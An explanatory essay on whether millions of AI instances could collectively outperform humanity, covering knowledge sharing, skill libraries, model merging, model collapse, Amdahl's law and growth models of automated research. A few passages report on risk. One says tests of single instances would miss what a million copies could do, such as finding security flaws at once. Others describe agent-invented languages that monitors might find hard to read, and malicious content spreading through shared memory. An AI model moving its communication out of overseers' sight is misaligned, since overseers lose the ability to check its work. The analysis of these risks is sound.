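A single team could not have all of this capacity, because customers already use much of it. Epoch AI estimated demand in May 2026 at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year, much faster than capacity. So the estimates support the numerical part of the comparison premise only if somebody is willing to give one project a large share of the world's chips.

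### How much the main proponents rely on numbers

The best-known description of such a population is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one model working 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Each copy is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so the scenario combines quality, speed and numbers. Most of its force might come from the quality of the individual copies.

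Amodei thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. With more people looking, somebody might well have noticed sooner. Many of these discoveries are also independent, so different groups could pursue them at the same time. But Amodei points out that the same few people often make them, which he takes as a sign of skill. If he is right, a million average biologists might help much less than better ones would.

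He also expects other limits to matter more as intelligence becomes plentiful, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from extra pilots. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them.

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel comes closer to the pure argument, because he imagines AI workers who are only as good as the best people. He asks what Google could do with a million copies of its top engineers. A company could copy whole teams that work well together, and its AI chief executive could run enough copies to review every piece of code and answer every customer. Ordinary companies can't reproduce themselves this way because they can't clone the people who make them successful.

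Patel quotes Henrich on collective brains and argues that AI firms would have two main advantages, a massive population and perfect transfer of knowledge. He gives his account only a 25% chance of being roughly right. Its weakest point is his claim that population size is the key input for new ideas, since the evidence from foragers is mixed. Perfect transfer preserves ideas without creating any, but Patel expects new ones to come from experiments and lucky mistakes. He also thinks firms would still need the test of profit and loss, because a firm that relied only on internal planning could lose touch with its market.

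Genewein and colleagues start from an AI system no better than the median person. They estimate that *effective compute*, which combines more chips, better chips and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, enough to run more instances than there are people for every instance running today. They think an AI population's culture could eventually develop much faster than ours, because people have to compress what they know to share it through slow channels such as speech.

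Genewein and colleagues are less sure how a population of AI instances would gain from its size. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from specialisation. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, however many physics books he owned. Today's AI teams benefit mostly from working in parallel, since their "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such a uniform group can gain from more than parallel work.

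James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas put the most weight on the culture premise. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they argue that each earlier leap in intelligence created a new social unit of thinking and did not come from better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate for longer than a human lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, but the system still worked. Language models learn from the writing this history produced, so a new instance inherits a good deal of human culture.

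The earliest example Evans and his co-authors give is that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups. This fits the argument poorly, because if group life made individual primates cleverer, then individual brains did improve. Evans and his co-authors also expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of agents in mixed groups, and do not draw the argument's conclusion that the agents alone would outdo humanity.

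### Collective stupidity

The network scientist Petter Holme replied to Evans and his colleagues in a short blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). He objects that groups produce stupidity as well as intelligence. He suggests that collective intelligence may have outweighed collective stupidity for most of history, bringing knowledge to its present state, but that the two may now cancel out. If so, neither people nor AI agents would get much further. As evidence, he mentions public debates about AI and the diminishing returns to academic science.

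The record of science supports only a weaker version of this objection to the scaling premise. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips. The extra researchers kept the improvement going, which they could not have done if intelligence and stupidity had cancelled out. Each researcher contributed far less than before, but harder problems explain that at least as well as stupidity does.

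Diminishing returns also matter less if the number of researchers can grow fast enough. At 4.6-fold growth a year, a population of agents would increase 18-fold in under two years. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because faster research reaches harder problems sooner, and many experiments would need more equipment as well as more researchers.

The experiment in which people learned to sort a hidden sequence gives Holme better support, because groups whose members could not choose whom to learn from often lost their best methods. This suggests that adding members to an AI team helps where somebody can reliably recognise good work. A computer can check a formal proof, for example, but a business strategy or a theory of history is much harder to check.

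Human knowledge also doesn't appear to have reached a limit. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in a single batch and faster ways to multiply matrices. These results are evidence against a limit, but they may be due more to better individual models than to larger groups, so they don't show that collectives were responsible for the progress.

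Holme's doubts about method are harder to answer. He thinks people should stop arguing from analogies with human society, and admits that he has just done so himself. AI agents may come to differ from people in ways that make the analogy useless. Human history can support the culture premise and gives some reason to believe the scaling premise, but only evidence about AI can establish the comparison premise. Holme also distrusts breakthroughs promised by people with vested interests. Amodei runs an AI company, and Google employs Evans, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and most of Genewein's co-authors. Their interests don't make them wrong, but are a good reason to check their evidence carefully.

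### Why the argument matters for catastrophic risk

If the argument is right, AI could become dangerous without anyone building a mind of superhuman quality. A developer might test a model, find that it can do nothing a capable person couldn't, and then run a million instances on hardware it already has. Tests of single instances would miss what the million could do together, such as searching most of the world's important software for security flaws at once. The group could also become more capable without a new model if somebody bought more chips. The danger would depend partly on whether the instances pursued a common goal. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's warning that a country of geniuses may pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, although his geniuses are individually superhuman. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas worry that policymakers who expect one giant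 mind will try to prevent a technology that may never exist, and neglect the rules and institutions that large populations of agents would need.

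## Storing and passing on what the group learns

Human groups became powerful because each generation could start roughly where the last one finished. AI instances need some equivalent, since what an instance learns disappears with its context when its work ends. Without one, even a million instances would start every task with the same knowledge.

Henrich's model gives a sense of how much accumulation is worth. If *N* people try a task from scratch, the best result is on average β(0.577 + ln *N*) above the most common one, where β measures how widely the results spread. With a million people, that comes to 14.4β. With a thousand, it is only 7.5β. But if a second thousand copy the best result without loss and then vary it as widely as the first thousand did, their own best reaches 15β. Two thousand attempts in two rounds beat a million attempts in one. (This assumes that improvements stay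 equally easy to find as skill rises, which is generous.)

### When copying is exact

If the copying loss α falls to zero while β stays the same, Henrich's equation becomes

change in mean skill = β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Without the loss, a group of any size improves, so there is no threshold population. A lone learner improves only because the model's bell curve is lopsided; with a symmetrical curve, they would neither gain nor lose skill on average. Removing the loss has the same effect as multiplying the group's size by e^(α/β). For a skill with a copying ratio of 7, the multiplier is about 1,100, so ten exact copiers would improve as fast as 11,000 ordinary learners.

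Growth still depends on β, so skill never rises if nobody tries anything different. When people copy a skill, the same guesswork produces both the losses and the lucky improvements. A software agent can separate them by copying a file exactly, trying a variation, and going back to the original if the variation is worse. An AI population could therefore lose nothing in copying and still try as many variations as it has the resources to test, although copies of one model may all try similar things.

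However, α measures lost skill, and copying a file exactly does not guarantee that the next agent will use it well.

### Shared files and databases

The simplest way for instances to share a discovery is to write it down. One agent saves a note, a result or some working code, and others search for it and read it into their contexts. Storing it takes few resources, but every reader has to process the text. If 10,000 agents each read a 1,300-token note, they process 13 million tokens in total. The note also leaves out whatever its writer did not notice or did not think worth recording.

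*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a shared memory can fail. An agent may read something it has no right to see, or keep using a customer's old address after another agent has changed it. It may also find two contradictory entries with no way to choose between them, or a claim that nobody can trace to its source. The team, some of whom work for the vendor, tested a commercial memory service. The service traced all 50 test chains of derived facts back to the right writers, but its near-duplicate filter sometimes rejected a correction before the contradiction detector could examine it. Designers can easily make this mistake because a correction often repeats most of the entry it corrects.

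*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 14.7 percent of reported issues to memory and shared state, most often because agents lost access to information the system already had. Even when models in the 400 scenarios of *STALE* (2026) recognised that a memory was outdated, they often failed to act on the newer information.

A shared memory can also preserve bad habits. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) found that agents picked up a preference for long answers when they used records from earlier agents that had been rewarded for them, even when only a fifth of the records had the bias. A bias towards citing authority did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs, so the effect depends on the habit. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), malicious content spreads more readily among agents that share a memory than among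 agents with separate ones.

### Libraries of reusable skills

Agent developers use the term *skill* for a folder of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and templates. An agent loads the folder when it needs it. An early example was the library of routines that the agent Voyager built up for the game Minecraft. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections.

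Li and colleagues tested how skills affected 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks, such as analysing scientific data or finding security flaws. Skills written or chosen by experts raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. But when agents wrote their own skills before starting, their success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some of these skills contained confidently stated mistakes, the agents didn't read others, and writing them used up effort. The agents had no experience of the task when they wrote, so this result is weak evidence about skills that record lessons already learned.

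As a library grows, finding the right skill becomes a problem of its own. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, gave agents access to about 34,000 real skills and made the search progressively more realistic. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, were:

| Skills available | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with orders to load them | 55.4% |
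| The right skills, to load or ignore | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the whole library, including the right skills | 40.1% |
| A search of the library without the right skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Two other models did slightly worse with the last kind of search than with no skills. Newer models may choose better, but the pattern matches the human experiments in which people needed to know whom to copy.

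Copies of one model have an advantage in passing on skills. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) reports that, on 87 percent of tasks, at least one model gained nothing from a skill available to all of them. If every agent runs the same model, a skill that works for one should usually work for the rest.

### Hinton's argument about weights

Text is a slow way to pass on what a neural network has learned. Geoffrey Hinton argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023) that identical digital models can share their learning directly. Thousands of copies can each train on a different dataset, then adopt the average of all the copies' weight changes. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so a connection strength from one brain would be useless in another.

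For a single step of training, the method is exact. Suppose *K* copies have the same weights θ, and copy *k* works out from its own data that its weights should move in the direction *g*ₖ. Every copy then makes the same update:

new θ = θ + η(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ)/*K*, with *k* running up to *K*,

where η sets the size of the step. The best direction for the combined data is simply the average of the separate directions, so each copy learns what it would have learned from all *K* datasets at once. Developers already train large models across thousands of chips in this way.

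In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits at a time. Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of one of his talks, puts a sentence at about 100 bits. On these figures, one exchange carries as much as ten billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to say them, while a 10-gigabit connection could send a trillion bits in 100 seconds.

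The comparison exaggerates the advantage because the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much is learned. Many of the copies' changes overlap, and a sentence can convey much more than 100 bits' worth if the listener already knows a lot. Telling a biologist in 2005 that bacterial immune systems could edit genes would have taken one sentence and saved years of work. Sharing weights is still better for passing on skills that nobody can put into words.

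### Merging copies that trained separately

The main objection to Hinton's picture is that it works only while the copies stay nearly identical. *Fine-tuning*, or further training on narrower data, tends to make a model worse at other things. If one copy is trained on law and another on chemistry, their weights move in different directions, and the average of the two may be good at neither. Nobody has shown how to merge a million separately fine-tuned copies into one model with all their skills.

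Copies can avoid the problem by averaging often, as they do in ordinary training, but then they have to exchange huge amounts of data throughout. Merging them only at the end would be far cheaper. The basic method subtracts the original weights θ₀ from those of each specialist and adds the differences back together:

merged θ = θ₀ + *c*₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + *c*₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

The numbers *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on set how much each specialist counts.

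Merging a few specialist models now works well. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) merged groups of three specialists that had started from the same model. The merged model kept 99.0 percent of the specialists' gains at 8 billion parameters and 87.3 percent at 1.7 billion. Results were worse when the specialists' skills overlapped more. Merging takes minutes on an ordinary processor, although choosing good settings requires extra tests. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adds a step that adapts the specialists before merging. Its best merges of five specialists slightly outperformed the specialists on average.

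Larger numbers look less promising. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from up to nine specialists each. The average prediction error followed the formula

error = floor + *A*/(*k* + *b*),

where *k* is the number of specialists, *A* depends on the size of the model and *b* is small. Most of the gains had arrived by the fifth or sixth specialist. In the team's explanation, averaging cancels out the random differences between specialists, which leaves the changes they have in common. More specialists make that average more precise, but they do not each add a new skill, and only a larger model lowers the floor. Hinton's thousands of copies would therefore need to synchronise while they learn.

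Training specialist models separately for longer can make the model merged from them less accurate. In the vision experiments of *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), specialists trained for 2,048 steps were 1.6 points more accurate than those trained for 256, but under several common merging methods, the models merged from them were about 3 points less accurate than those merged from the 256-step specialists.

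Some leading developers instead use *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate several specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this as a way to avoid the performance loss that often comes with merging. Distillation takes more computing than merging. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues needed 18 to 26 hours of chip time for the simplest form, and about 400 for a form in which the specialists score the new model's own attempts. Both forms recovered nearly all the specialists' gains.

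### Adding knowledge to a model that already works

A population that keeps making discoveries would have to add them to its weights repeatedly. Each addition risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training disrupts what a model learned earlier.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* using invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold. They trained a small model on 20 of these facts in sequence, then asked it about the first 19. The model answered 1 percent of the questions correctly when training had repeated a single statement of each fact, and 46 percent when training had used 24 varied examples of each. How they taught the later facts affected the model's recall much more than how they had taught the earlier ones.

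The earlier facts had not vanished completely, since even when the model got every question about a fact wrong, it usually still assigned the statement a higher probability than it had before training. But the original model scored 91 percent when the fact was in its prompt, although the marking was more lenient. For storing separate facts, a shared database is currently cheaper and more reliable than training.

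Researchers have responded partly by moving learning out of the weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards memories, skill libraries and rules that agents can revise without changing the model. It also reviews methods that protect old knowledge during training. In one study, mixing a small share of the original data into the new data let models of up to 10 billion parameters learn from new text with almost no loss on the old. This method suits occasional updates with large batches of material better than adding each discovery as it arrives.

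### Training a successor on the group's output

Instances can also share what they learn through occasional updates. They send their best work to a central training run, which gives all of them the same new weights. The developer pays for one training run however many instances use the result, and nobody has to merge anything. But the updated model learns only from what earlier instances wrote down, including their mistakes.

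Passing on what a group learns can go badly wrong. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

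Rare material disappears first. If something appears in one document in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 documents will miss it about 37 percent of the time. When that happens, the next model can't learn it and later models can't recover it. This resembles the random loss of skills that Henrich considered for Tasmania. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) explains a similar prediction from research on people who learn from one another in a chain. If each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the chain drifts away from the evidence and towards what learners already expect.

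Shumailov's team replaced most or all of the original data in every generation, which a sensible developer would avoid. When they kept a tenth of it, the decline was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it, and the error stayed within a fixed limit. Collapse is therefore avoidable, but a population that avoids it won't improve unless it also selects its better work.

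*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) shows how important selection can be. Four different models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, solved mathematics and science problems. A solution entered their shared memory only if every other model judged it correct. The models ranked the accepted solutions for quality and trained on the best ones, over several rounds. Their average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, 2.9 to 6.5 points more than with the best method that trained each model alone.

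Across all four models, the average score rose from 41.5 to 54.8 percent. Without the check by other models, it fell to 37.8 percent, even though both populations trained on their own work. However, these were small models working on problems with clear answers, and in a mixed group the weaker models could partly catch up by learning from the stronger ones. A population of identical copies would not improve in that way.

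### Do agents build on one another's discoveries?

Several experiments have tested whether agents can accumulate knowledge without retraining. In *Language and Experience* (2025), each agent had two lives in an unfamiliar video game and then wrote advice for the next agent. After ten generations in each of ten games, performance had improved in every game that the first agent had not already mastered, though less steadily where the important lessons were hard to put into words. Earlier, chains of eight people doing something similar had improved about as quickly as individuals with unlimited lives. Accumulation therefore made up for short lives in both cases, but it did not clearly let the group do more than one long-lived learner could.

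Agents can also pass on things that some of them could not invent. In *GlossoGen* (2026), only fairly strong models could develop a new language for working together, but some of these languages could then spread to weaker models. People who monitor AI agents might find such a language hard to read. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world where agents extended one another's creations and set up rules and institutions, but only under suitable conditions. In other runs, the societies collapsed.

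None of this shows that agents do better by sharing what they learn than by working separately. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, tested that directly by comparing groups that had used the same total number of tokens. They began with a game in which ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. A simple algorithm did better when it could see what others had chosen, but three language models did worse, earning an estimated 30 to 52 percent less per token than when they worked alone.

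Copying was usually sensible. In 93 percent of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, the copied option was better than anything the agent had found for itself. But once agents could see a good option, they stopped looking for better ones. Some also used so many tokens deciding which agent to copy that they had none left to act.

The second experiment was closer to real cumulative culture. Over 49 rounds, groups of five agents wrote skill files for following complicated instructions, and each agent could revise a skill privately or copy one from another agent. Jha and colleagues scored the skills on 200 unseen examples. They ran six groups in each condition with two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash.

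By the end, 83 percent of the GPT-OSS skills and 57 percent of the GLM skills had passed from one agent to another and been revised further. Yet at equal cost, agents that shared skills were only 0.14 points more accurate than separate agents with GPT-OSS and 0.98 points more accurate with GLM, and neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-OSS did reach about the same accuracy with a third fewer learning tokens, partly because agents that copied a skill didn't have to test a new one.

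The groups had also narrowed their search. The five final skills in a GPT-OSS group usually descended from a single early revision, compared with nearly five when agents worked alone. In Henrich's terms, the agents had reduced α at the expense of β.

This was a demanding test of the scaling premise, but not of what a well-run AI team could do, because the agents pursued their own scores, all trained on the same 100 examples, and had no instructions to explore different ideas. Better timing of copying seemed to help on its own. When Jha and colleagues gave each GLM agent four chances to copy and spread them across the run, the groups finished 2.4 points above those that did all their copying early, because the other agents had time to produce something worth copying.

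## Dividing work among many instances

Even if instances share everything they learn, most of them could go to waste without useful work to do at the same time. A thousand instances help only to the extent that somebody can divide the task into separate pieces and combine the results.

### What can be split and what must wait

A thousand translators could translate a thousand letters in the time it takes to do one, since none of them needs to see another's letter. Drug development is much harder to divide. Chemists can make many candidate compounds in parallel, but they have to make a compound before anyone can test it, and the early tests determine which trials are worth running.

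*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps it unlocks. The longest chain of arrows limits how quickly a team of any size can finish. If a task has 20 one-hour steps and its longest chain has ten, a team needs at least ten hours, which is half the time a lone worker needs.

Chai's simulations score a team by the share of steps it finishes, which roughly corresponds to throughput, and by the value of the best step it reaches, which roughly corresponds to reach. For example, a large team searching for a better way to train a model could try every variation on the first recipe without getting near a much better one that only emerges after 20 rounds of revision.

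Extra workers can sometimes shorten a project whose steps would otherwise be done one after another, but the amount of work grows quickly. Suppose a researcher plans to run ten experiments in a row, and each has two possible results that determine which experiment comes next. A large team could run all 1,023 experiments that might come up at the same time, then use the results of the ten that turned out to matter. Each extra step roughly doubles the number of experiments, so a sequence of twenty would require about a million. This approach works only if the team can list the possible next steps in advance.

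### Amdahl's law

The *serial fraction* is the share of a task whose steps must wait for earlier steps, however many workers there are. If *s* is the serial fraction and *N* is the number of workers, Amdahl's law gives

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

Suppose a task takes one worker 100 hours, and five of those hours are serial. A thousand workers still need five hours for the serial part, but they finish the other 95 hours of work in under six minutes. The whole task takes 5.095 hours, which is 19.6 times as fast as one worker. No number of workers can make it more than 20 times as fast, because the serial part always takes five hours.

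| Serial fraction | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | 1 million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

A million instances working on one task can get half the possible benefit only if no more than about a millionth of the work must be done in sequence, which is true of very few intellectual tasks.

Faster thinking shortens the serial part as well. If every worker thinks *v* times as fast, the speedup is multiplied by *v*. A thousand instances running at human speed would finish the 100-hour task 19.6 times as fast as one person. If each ran at 50 times human speed, they would finish it about 980 times as fast.

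But faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster. If one of the five serial hours is spent waiting for an experiment, the same thousand fast instances finish only about 92 times as fast as one person. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this reasoning to science as a whole. If AI makes 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, all the work together gets done only about 65 percent faster.

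Amdahl's law assumes a fixed task, but people who get more workers often take on a bigger one. A drug company with a thousand times as many chemists might screen a thousand times as many compounds, with roughly the same wait at the end. Gustafson's law covers this case. If a thousand workers spend 5 percent of their time on serial steps and share the rest equally, one worker would need about 950 times as long to do it all. Extra workers can therefore remain useful well past the point where they stop making any single project faster, although the bigger project may not be worth much more than the smaller one.

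### When more attempts solve harder problems

Some problems can't be divided, but many instances can each attempt the whole problem. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a thousand attempts give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and ten thousand make it almost certain.

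Assigning more instances to the same problem expands what a team can solve only when a single attempt usually fails but has a real chance of success. If the probability *p* that one attempt succeeds is 0.9, most of the extra attempts are wasted, and the team would solve more problems in the same time by spreading out.

Even where extra attempts help, the gains tend to come slowly. Making ten times as many attempts makes it feasible to solve problems that are up to ten times less likely to be solved by any one attempt. Suppose there are about as many problems that a single attempt has between a one in 100 and a one in 1,000 chance of solving as there are with a chance between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and so on for each lower tenfold range. Then each tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of new problems, whether it is from one to ten or from 100 million to a billion.

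The calculation also depends on a reliable checker. Imagine a checker that accepts every right answer but also accepts 1 percent of the wrong ones. With *p* at one in a thousand, about ten wrong answers get through for every right one. A team that picks one of the accepted answers at random is right about 9 percent of the time, and further attempts don't improve that figure, because they add wrong answers as fast as right ones. Without any checker, the team is back to one in a thousand. (Copies of one model also tend to repeat one another's mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent.)

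Checking partial results can make a group of instances far more likely to solve a long problem. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and an instance gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt then succeeds about once in a million tries. But if a checker can examine each step separately, ten instances can try the first step, pass on a correct version, and then all start on the second. They finish all 20 steps 98 percent of the time, with the same total work as ten complete attempts. Dividing the problem this way lets the group solve harder problems, but the work still takes 20 rounds because the steps must be done in order.

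Formal mathematics suits this approach because a proof breaks up into smaller results and a computer can check each one. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### A test of Amdahl's law on AI teams

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Amdahl's law, which comes from work on computer processors, also applies to teams of language models. Unlike processors, language models can misunderstand their instructions or overwrite each other's files. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, after a preprint in March.

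In one experiment, teams of one to five agents worked on three kinds of programming job: writing a library of mathematical functions, analysing simulated data and drawing an image with code. Each job had 20 subtasks and came in three versions. In the highly parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent of one another. The mixed version had a chain of ten subtasks and ten independent ones, and in the highly serial version 16 depended on one another. All the agents in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

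In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks to agents in advance. For five agents, Amdahl's law gives speedups of about 3.6 for highly parallel jobs, 1.7 for mixed jobs and 1.2 for highly serial jobs. The real teams' speedups followed the same order, with almost no gain on highly serial jobs. The preprint reports a typical speedup of 2.19 on highly parallel jobs, significantly below the theoretical value. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash teams caused most of the shortfall, while the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6 teams and the theoretical value was not statistically significant.

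The theoretical value is less of a limit than the preprint suggests, because Amdahl's formula assumes that the other agents sit idle during the serial steps. In the mixed jobs, one agent could work through the chain while another did the ten independent subtasks. If all the subtasks took equally long, the two agents would finish twice as fast as one, but the formula gives a speedup of only 1.33. The experiment therefore shows fairly clearly that dependencies limit AI teams, but it doesn't show that the limit follows Amdahl's formula.

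In the second experiment, the agents had to divide the work themselves. The median speedup across all the jobs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19, as agents edited the same file at once or started subtasks too early. Messages also multiplied as teams grew. But faster agents in self-organised teams could pick up unfinished work, so agents waited a median of 1.42 seconds per round for their slowest teammate, compared with 2.64 seconds when the assignments were fixed.

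On highly serial jobs with fixed assignments, teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. When agents organised themselves, larger teams used more tokens without achieving a greater speedup.

The researchers used only five agents, far fewer than a million, and set all the dependencies beforehand. In research, somebody has to discover the dependencies, which probably makes the work harder to divide. But poor self-organisation may be easier to fix than a long chain of dependent steps, because a better coordinator would help agents organise but can't do much about the chain.

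### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Growth economists have their own way of describing how research scales. A common version is

*g* = θ*R*^λ / *A*^β,

where *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level that technology has reached, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast, because 1,000^0.5 is 31.6. At 0.75, they make progress about 178 times as fast.

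The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of technology with the number of researchers producing it, and found falling research productivity nearly everywhere they looked. The 18-fold increase in researchers needed to keep up Moore's law is their estimate. For the American economy as a whole, they concluded that research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

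Their measure does not by itself separate harder ideas from duplicated work. If λ is 1, the extra chip researchers offset an 18-fold increase in difficulty. If λ is 0.5, 18 times as many researchers did only about four times as much effective research, so difficulty rose about fourfold and duplication explains the rest. Better coordination among AI instances might reduce duplication, but it would not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

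The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests a further problem, which he calls the "production-progress paradox". Individual researchers have become more productive while, by most measures, science as a whole has slowed. He thinks people can see productivity rise immediately but can recognise progress only in retrospect, so they aim for productivity instead. A large AI team that rewards its members for finished papers or completed experiments could easily make the same mistake.

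Economists use this kind of equation to ask whether AI research could accelerate itself. Suppose AI does all the research, and better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. Then *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Historical data can help us estimate which is larger, because when technology grows at a steady rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

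*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a richer model of this sort, in which progress in one field helps others and higher output funds more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work elsewhere produces a singularity, meaning runaway growth, within six years.

### Trammell's argument about parallelization

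An equation like the one above sets no limit on how fast research can go, given enough researchers. If λ = 0.5, making an improvement in ten minutes that would normally take a year means speeding up research about 53,000 times. By the equation, that would take 2.8 billion times as many researchers.

The economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding workers can't speed up progress without limit. His example is a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Extra engineers can't eliminate this delay unless they have something like a sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line, which would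 let them run many tests at once.

Trammell uses *parallelization technology* to mean anything that lets more workers divide, coordinate and recombine research. The simulator is one example, and Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is another. In his model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the parallelization technology. If current methods can make use of 10,000 researchers, a million will achieve no more than 10,000 would. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, which would explain why growth models could leave out the technology. A rapidly growing population of AI researchers could make the technology scarcer instead.

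He identifies two obstacles in AI research. The first is that experiments have *serial depth*, because each stage of training a model starts from the result of the stage before. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances can shorten each one. The second is that researchers need to coordinate, by making different plans, learning from one another's results and combining their work.

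Running every possible experiment at once would not get around this. Even if every weight in a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Trammell calculates that storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. An invented example makes the possibilities easier to compare. Suppose each step forward doubles the number of AI researchers, but the next step takes 1.5 times as much research. The first step takes a year, and already uses as many researchers as can usefully work together. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

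1. *Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs.* The number of researchers who can work together doubles with each step, so each step takes 75 percent as long as the one before. Progress explodes within four years, just as the conventional models predict.
2. *It improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier.* If the usable number rises 1.6-fold with each step, each step takes about 94 percent as long as the last. Progress still explodes, but the explosion takes up to 16 years.
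3. *It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.* If the usable number rises 1.5-fold, it exactly keeps up with the growing difficulty. Every step takes a year, and progress never accelerates, although automating research may still have raised the growth rate at the start.

The same historical data on algorithms and researchers could fit all three. Trammell therefore thinks the usual evidence for an intelligence explosion is incomplete, though he still considers a technological explosion likely. He also expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies can easily share what they know, but he treats this as a large one-time gain. A population that keeps growing would eventually need further improvements in coordination, and finding them would take more research.

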